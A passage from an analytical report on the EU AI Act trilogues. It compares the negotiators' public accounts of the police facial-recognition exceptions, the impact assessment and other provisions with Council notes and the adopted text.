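The counter-demands seem to have had some effect. The December text let police categorise people by race, politics or religion where the trait had a direct link to a specific crime or threat. France had wanted to search for suspected extremists by a badge or accessory showing their beliefs. The adopted Act does not contain the December exception. Its own exception, for labelling and filtering lawfully acquired data and for categorising biometric data in law enforcement, is so awkwardly worded that it is hard to tell how much it permits.

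### The criticism and the negotiators' answers

EDRi objected that the EU had "taken steps to legalise live public facial recognition across the bloc". The Act legalises nothing by itself, because each country must pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions, and it may pass a stricter one or none at all. But EDRi had a point politically, since a government that wants such a law can now present it as the European standard. Tudorache answered that the Act offered "strong safeguards" against abuses by public authorities. The official who described the night of talks also defended the result, saying that an independent national authority would have to authorise every product. That claim is overstated, given the emergency procedures and the exemption for first identifications.

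Amnesty International's *Bloc's decision to not ban public mass surveillance in AI Act* adds that European companies can still export systems that are banned in the EU, such as social scoring. Parliament's mandate had covered such exports, but the adopted Act does not. Neither Benifei nor Tudorache addressed this in their statements on the deal.

The agreement of 8 December was a set of political decisions, and staff wrote much of the legal text afterwards. Svenja Hahn, who had negotiated for Renew, said that the text of 22 December let police use facial recognition on recordings without a court's approval, and that the negotiators had not agreed to this, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an 'attack on civil rights'*. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) reports that she blamed the Spanish presidency.

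She was at least partly right. The European Parliament had announced that police could search recordings only for someone convicted or suspected of a serious crime, but Article 26(10) of the Act refers to any criminal offence. Police need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority for a targeted search, but not to identify a suspect for the first time. The presidency had proposed almost the same exemption in October.

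The governments had a reasonable objection to Parliament's original limit, which relied on a treaty list of cross-border crimes. As the presidency pointed out in its October note, that list includes corruption but not murder. The negotiators could have solved this by using the list of crimes they had just agreed for live identification, but they instead removed the requirement that the crime be serious.

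Reclaim Your Face's *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* mainly blames France, but also blames Parliament's lead negotiators for failing to stop it. The coalition says Spanish officials had promised no substantive changes after 8 December. Biometric Update's article on Hahn's accusation includes no reply from the presidency or the co-rapporteurs.

### The bans in use

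The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. In guidelines published that month, the Commission interpreted the ban on emotion recognition at work broadly, to also protect job applicants. It interpreted the predictive policing ban more narrowly, generally excluding software that forecasts where crimes will happen, without assessing particular people. The S&D's June statement had celebrated a ban on predictive policing, which many people would take to include such software.

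Police in Frankfurt began using live facial recognition in the summer of 2025. A paper tabled in the German Bundestag argues that the exceptions largely cancel out the ban, since mere suspicion of a crime is enough. This argument omits the crime list and the need for authorisation, though how much authorisation protects people depends on what the authority is willing to approve. The Czech interior ministry wants courts to be able to authorise airport searches for whole "predefined categories of persons", according to Reclaim Your Face's *On the ground*. Courts would then no longer have to decide whether a search for a particular person is justified.

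Tech Policy Press' *One year on, EU AI Act collides with new political reality* reports that Hungary has legalised facial recognition at Pride marches. Attending a banned march is a minor offence there, far less serious than any offence listed in the AI Act's Annex II, so police could not lawfully use live identification to find the participants. They might argue that they are only comparing recorded images. To prevent such evasion, the Act also treats identification after "limited short delays" as live, but does not specify how long a short delay is.

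In 2026, the EU extended the Act's list of bans for the first time, adding two prohibitions aimed at sexual deepfakes. La Moncloa's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026) credits the Spanish government, which proposed them after Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, generated nude images of women and minors. The same amendment delayed the high-risk rules, so the Act's requirement that police get authorisation to search recorded footage will not apply until December 2027.

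## How did Brando Benifei report on the talks, and do his accounts match the record?

Benifei's reports were mostly accurate, though he tended to make the talks sound further along than the Council did. The S&D Group's assessments of the result are less reliable, partly because of what they leave out.

The three institutions published no minutes of the five trilogues, so most members of Parliament, like the public, depended on what the negotiators told them. Parliament's rules therefore required the negotiators to report back to the lead committees, Internal Market (IMCO) and Civil Liberties (LIBE).

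### The committee reports

The European Parliament (2024) lists four reports on the five rounds:

- on the June round, which the co-rapporteurs gave to both committees on 28 June;
- on the July round, which Benifei appears to have given to IMCO on 19 September;
- on the two October rounds together, by early November;
- on the December round, after the deal.

These reports sometimes came late. Benifei appeared in IMCO two months after the July round. The list includes no separate report on the round of 2–3 October. The committees formally heard that the talks on high-risk classification had failed in that round only after the negotiators had settled the matter on 24 October.

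The governments knew more, because before each of the last four rounds the Spanish presidency sent them a note on what had happened so far and which concessions it wanted to make. The notes were marked LIMITE, which kept them from the public at the time. They are now the best check on Benifei's accounts, but they are not neutral. The presidency was asking governments to make concessions, so it had little reason to make the talks sound easy. Benifei needed the committees' votes at the end, which gave him a strong reason to show them progress.

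The presidency also briefed the ambassadors after the rounds, but the published records of those briefings contain almost no detail. The AI Act entry in the Council of the European Union's *Summary Record, Permanent Representatives Committee* (2023) for 25 and 27 October is one sentence stating that the presidency "debriefed on the trilogue". The Council of the European Union (2023) recorded the briefing on the July round in the same way.

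### June and July

Benifei had little to report on 28 June. According to Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 10 July 2023* (2023), a trade body's summary of the meeting, he explained that the first trilogue had followed the plenary vote because time was short. He stressed the need to prevent AI from creating illegal content, and the committees also heard about Parliament's concerns over mass surveillance, predictive policing and biometric categorisation. These were Parliament's priorities rather than results, which fits the presidency's note of 10 July. In that note, the Council of the European Union recorded that the institutions had only outlined their priorities and that their staff had since met twice.

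The July round had a more ambitious agenda. The presidency hoped to settle both support for innovation and the fundamental rights impact assessment. The main question on innovation was regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI under a regulator's supervision. Parliament wanted every country to have at least one, while the Council wanted to leave this optional. The negotiators agreed on most of the innovation chapter but not on the impact assessment.

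Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament and EU Council negotiators close in on agreement* suggests that the news in Benifei's report of 19 September was about sandboxes. Council documents support this. Six days later, the presidency listed the sandbox articles as ready for political confirmation, but left out the articles on testing AI in real-world conditions outside sandboxes, which stayed open until December.

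For the S&D, the impact assessment mattered much more than sandboxes. In July, the presidency was prepared to require it only of public-sector users. By late November, it had added private companies that provide services of general interest. The Council was still far from Parliament's mandate, but it had moved closer in a way the public could not see at the time.

### The two October rounds

Agence Europe's and the presidency's accounts of the round of 2–3 October can both be true because they concern different parts of the law. Agence Europe reported that the negotiators had approved the requirements for high-risk systems. The presidency called the talks on three contested topics, including high-risk classification, "inconclusive". Classification determines which systems must meet those requirements.

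Benifei's account can be checked against the status of the requirements in the talks. In its September note, the Council of the European Union listed Articles 8 to 12, which cover matters such as risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping, as ready for confirmation. It listed the classification rules, in Article 6 and Annex III, separately as topics still to negotiate.

Even so, the press account was a little too broad. Articles 13 to 15 also contain requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, but were not on the September list. In late November, the two sides were still arguing over an exception for police in the human oversight article.

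Participants described the round of 24 October as "very bumpy and sluggish", according to Table.Media's *Negotiators make progress on AI Act* (2023). Benifei's report to the committees was more positive. According to the Advertising Information Group's summary, he reported agreement on Article 6 and on foundation models, with stricter obligations for the most powerful ones. The Council's November note confirms the agreement on Article 6 but records that "no agreements were made" on foundation models or the other topics explored that day.

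Benifei and the presidency probably meant different things by "agreement". In its October note, the Council of the European Union planned only to reach "a common understanding" on foundation models, which staff would then turn into a draft for the ambassadors to approve. IAPP's *EU on cusp of agreement on AI Act* (2023), a news item from a privacy professionals' association, cites a Euractiv report that the negotiators had developed general guidance on these models. They had apparently agreed on the approach, with stricter rules for the strongest models, and Benifei treated this as an agreement while the presidency did not.

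The presidency's description was safer, because France and Germany rejected binding rules on 10 November, only days after the committees had heard that the matter was on a good path. The only published wording of Benifei's remarks is the trade body's paraphrase, and he may have been more careful in the meeting.

A summary written for advertisers also gives little information about what he said on the S&D's other demands. *Regulatory Outlook*, a bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists the impact assessment and consultation rights for workers among the points still unresolved after the round, citing press reports.

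Eunews' *Spanish presidency wants to close the European AI Act trilogues today* (2023) still listed classification as one of three crucial open chapters on 6 December, despite the agreement on it. The Council's notes are better evidence, since classification is not among the twelve topics they list for the final round. The article's claim may refer to the police and biometric entries on the high-risk list, which did remain open.

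### 15 November: how firm was Parliament?

Five days after Parliament's representatives walked out of the technical meeting, Benifei and Tudorache spoke at an IAPP congress in Brussels. IAPP reported Benifei as saying there that Parliament "can't concede too much on law enforcement", but Agence Europe's headline on the event, *AI Act, European Parliament will not compromise on fundamental rights*, presents him as ruling out compromise altogether.

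He could have said both if he meant that Parliament would make concessions on police exceptions but not on the principle of protecting rights. But the distinction was weak, because Parliament had argued all year that live facial recognition was itself a question of fundamental rights. The quotation is the better guide to Parliament's position, since saying he couldn't concede too much suggests he expected to concede something, and Parliament was already considering a trade on live identification that month.

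The Council's next note does show Parliament holding firm on other points. On 24 November, the presidency told the ambassadors that Parliament appeared to have "no flexibility" to accept the Council's wording on national security. It also reported that Parliament "now insists" on a judge's approval before police could skip a conformity assessment, which suggests Parliament had hardened its position. Parliament later gave way on both national security and the judge's approval.

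Benifei was also open about wanting a deal quickly. He pointed to the American executive order on AI, the British safety summit and the G7's code of conduct, and said the EU wanted "to put our chip on the table". He was willing to leave some details undecided, perhaps for the AI Office to work out. Tudorache went further and called 6 December "the last date". Kai Zenner, an adviser to the EPP member Axel Voss, put the chance of finishing before the 2024 elections at 50–50.

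This candour probably did not help Parliament. When a negotiator announces a deadline, the other side can wait for it. The hardest questions about policing came up only in the last round. But the governments were also under pressure, because Spain badly wanted an agreement and its presidency ended in December.

### 6 December: openings in exchange for supervision

Minutes before the final round, Benifei spoke by video link to a Eunews event. Baccini reports that he expressed "moderate optimism", said the core of the law "has already been agreed upon", and named safety checks on the most powerful models and safeguards on surveillance as the two main disagreements.

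Benifei was right that most of the law was settled, if measured by the number of articles. The Council of the European Union counted most of Articles 16 to 85 as provisionally agreed by the end of the third round. But it is hard to describe the law as agreed at its core, because the twelve topics left for December included the bans, the impact assessment and foundation models, all of which had been on the S&D's June list.

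On policing, Benifei said Parliament had to balance "some openings" to the exceptions the Council wanted with independent supervision, "so that the state does not control itself". He thus publicly accepted, before the round began, that the complete ban on live facial recognition would not survive. He also described the eventual compromise on live identification quite well, since it pairs exceptions for police with outside authorisation.

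His forecast holds up less well for first identifications from recorded footage and for national security, where the Act requires no such authorisation.

### After the deal

In the statement Parliament published alongside the joint press conference, Benifei credited "the European Parliament's resilience" and said the law would keep rights and freedoms at the centre of AI's development. He mentioned sandboxes and the most powerful models but did not mention the police.

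Agence Europe wrote that Parliament's approach to foundation models seemed to have prevailed, but it headed its section on policing and national security "Victory for the EU Council on security issues". Benifei's statement is consistent with the first judgement and does not address the second.

Parliament's official announcement set out the police exceptions, but it made the safeguards sound stronger than they are in the law. Parliament wrote that police use of biometric identification would be "subject to prior judicial authorisation". The adopted Act also allows a body other than a judge to authorise the use, and in an emergency police can start before they have authorisation.

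### The S&D's December release

In its first verdict, *S&Ds lead the way to world's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence*, the S&D Group put the impact assessment at the top, announcing that "companies using high-risk AI systems will have to carry out an assessment". Read literally, this is wrong, because Article 27 exempts most private employers.

Parliament's own announcement of the same deal described the assessment as "applicable also to the insurance and banking sectors", and it would have had no reason to single out those sectors if every company were covered. The group also repeated the claim in March, when the text was final, saying that "deployers" would have to assess the impact on fundamental rights. The original sentence still has a reasonable defence, because some companies do have to carry out the assessment, the Council had originally wanted none, and when the group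 first made the claim it was explaining a political deal before staff had finished the legal text.

Other claims in the December release match the record more closely. The group took credit for extending the law's aims to democracy, the rule of law and the environment. The Council's general approach had no such wording, and the presidency asked governments in September to accept a reference to democracy and the rule of law. The final Article 1 mentions all three, although a statement of purpose does not by itself impose obligations on companies.

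The release is also accurate about workers. It says only that employers must inform workers and their representatives. Benifei admits in it that the Act cannot fully deal with AI at work, and he calls for a separate EU law. The release does not mention that Parliament had asked for consultation aimed at an agreement.

### "Without making any concessions"

On 13 March 2024, the day of Parliament's final vote, the S&D Group published *World's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence becomes a reality, thanks to S&Ds*. In it, Benifei says that in every round the group defended, "without making any concessions", the principle that fundamental rights deserve strong protection.

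The best case for this wording is that he is talking about a principle and his group, not the outcome. A group can argue for something throughout and still be outvoted or outbargained. Benifei negotiated for the whole of Parliament, so he may have accepted terms the S&D did not want. Vitanov, the group's shadow rapporteur in the civil liberties committee, could press its own views. The law also contains measures that the S&D had fought for and the Council had not offered, including the impact assessment.

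I doubt that many readers took it that way, and Benifei's next sentence makes that reading harder: "We delivered what we promised!" In June, the group had promised a ban on live facial recognition in public spaces. Neither the December release nor the March one mentions live facial recognition, although it was the first item on the June list. Benifei had also spoken in December of making openings to the Council's exceptions, which is a concession in the ordinary sense of the word.

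The March release also overstates several of the bans. Benifei says that AI "will not be able to predict whether a person might commit a crime", but the Act forbids such predictions only when they are based solely on profiling or personality traits. He also says that all AI-generated content "will be clearly indicated", but the Act mostly requires a machine-readable mark that people may never notice. It requires visible labels only for deepfakes and some texts.

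Without minutes, nobody outside the talks can check whether the S&D's representatives really conceded nothing in the room. The Council's notes show what the presidency was willing to offer before each round, and the law shows where the talks ended. Neither establishes who proposed exempting most private employers from the impact assessment, what Parliament received in return, or whether Benifei or Vitanov objected. The reported split between Benifei and García Pérez in the last round rests on press accounts and can't be checked against minutes either.
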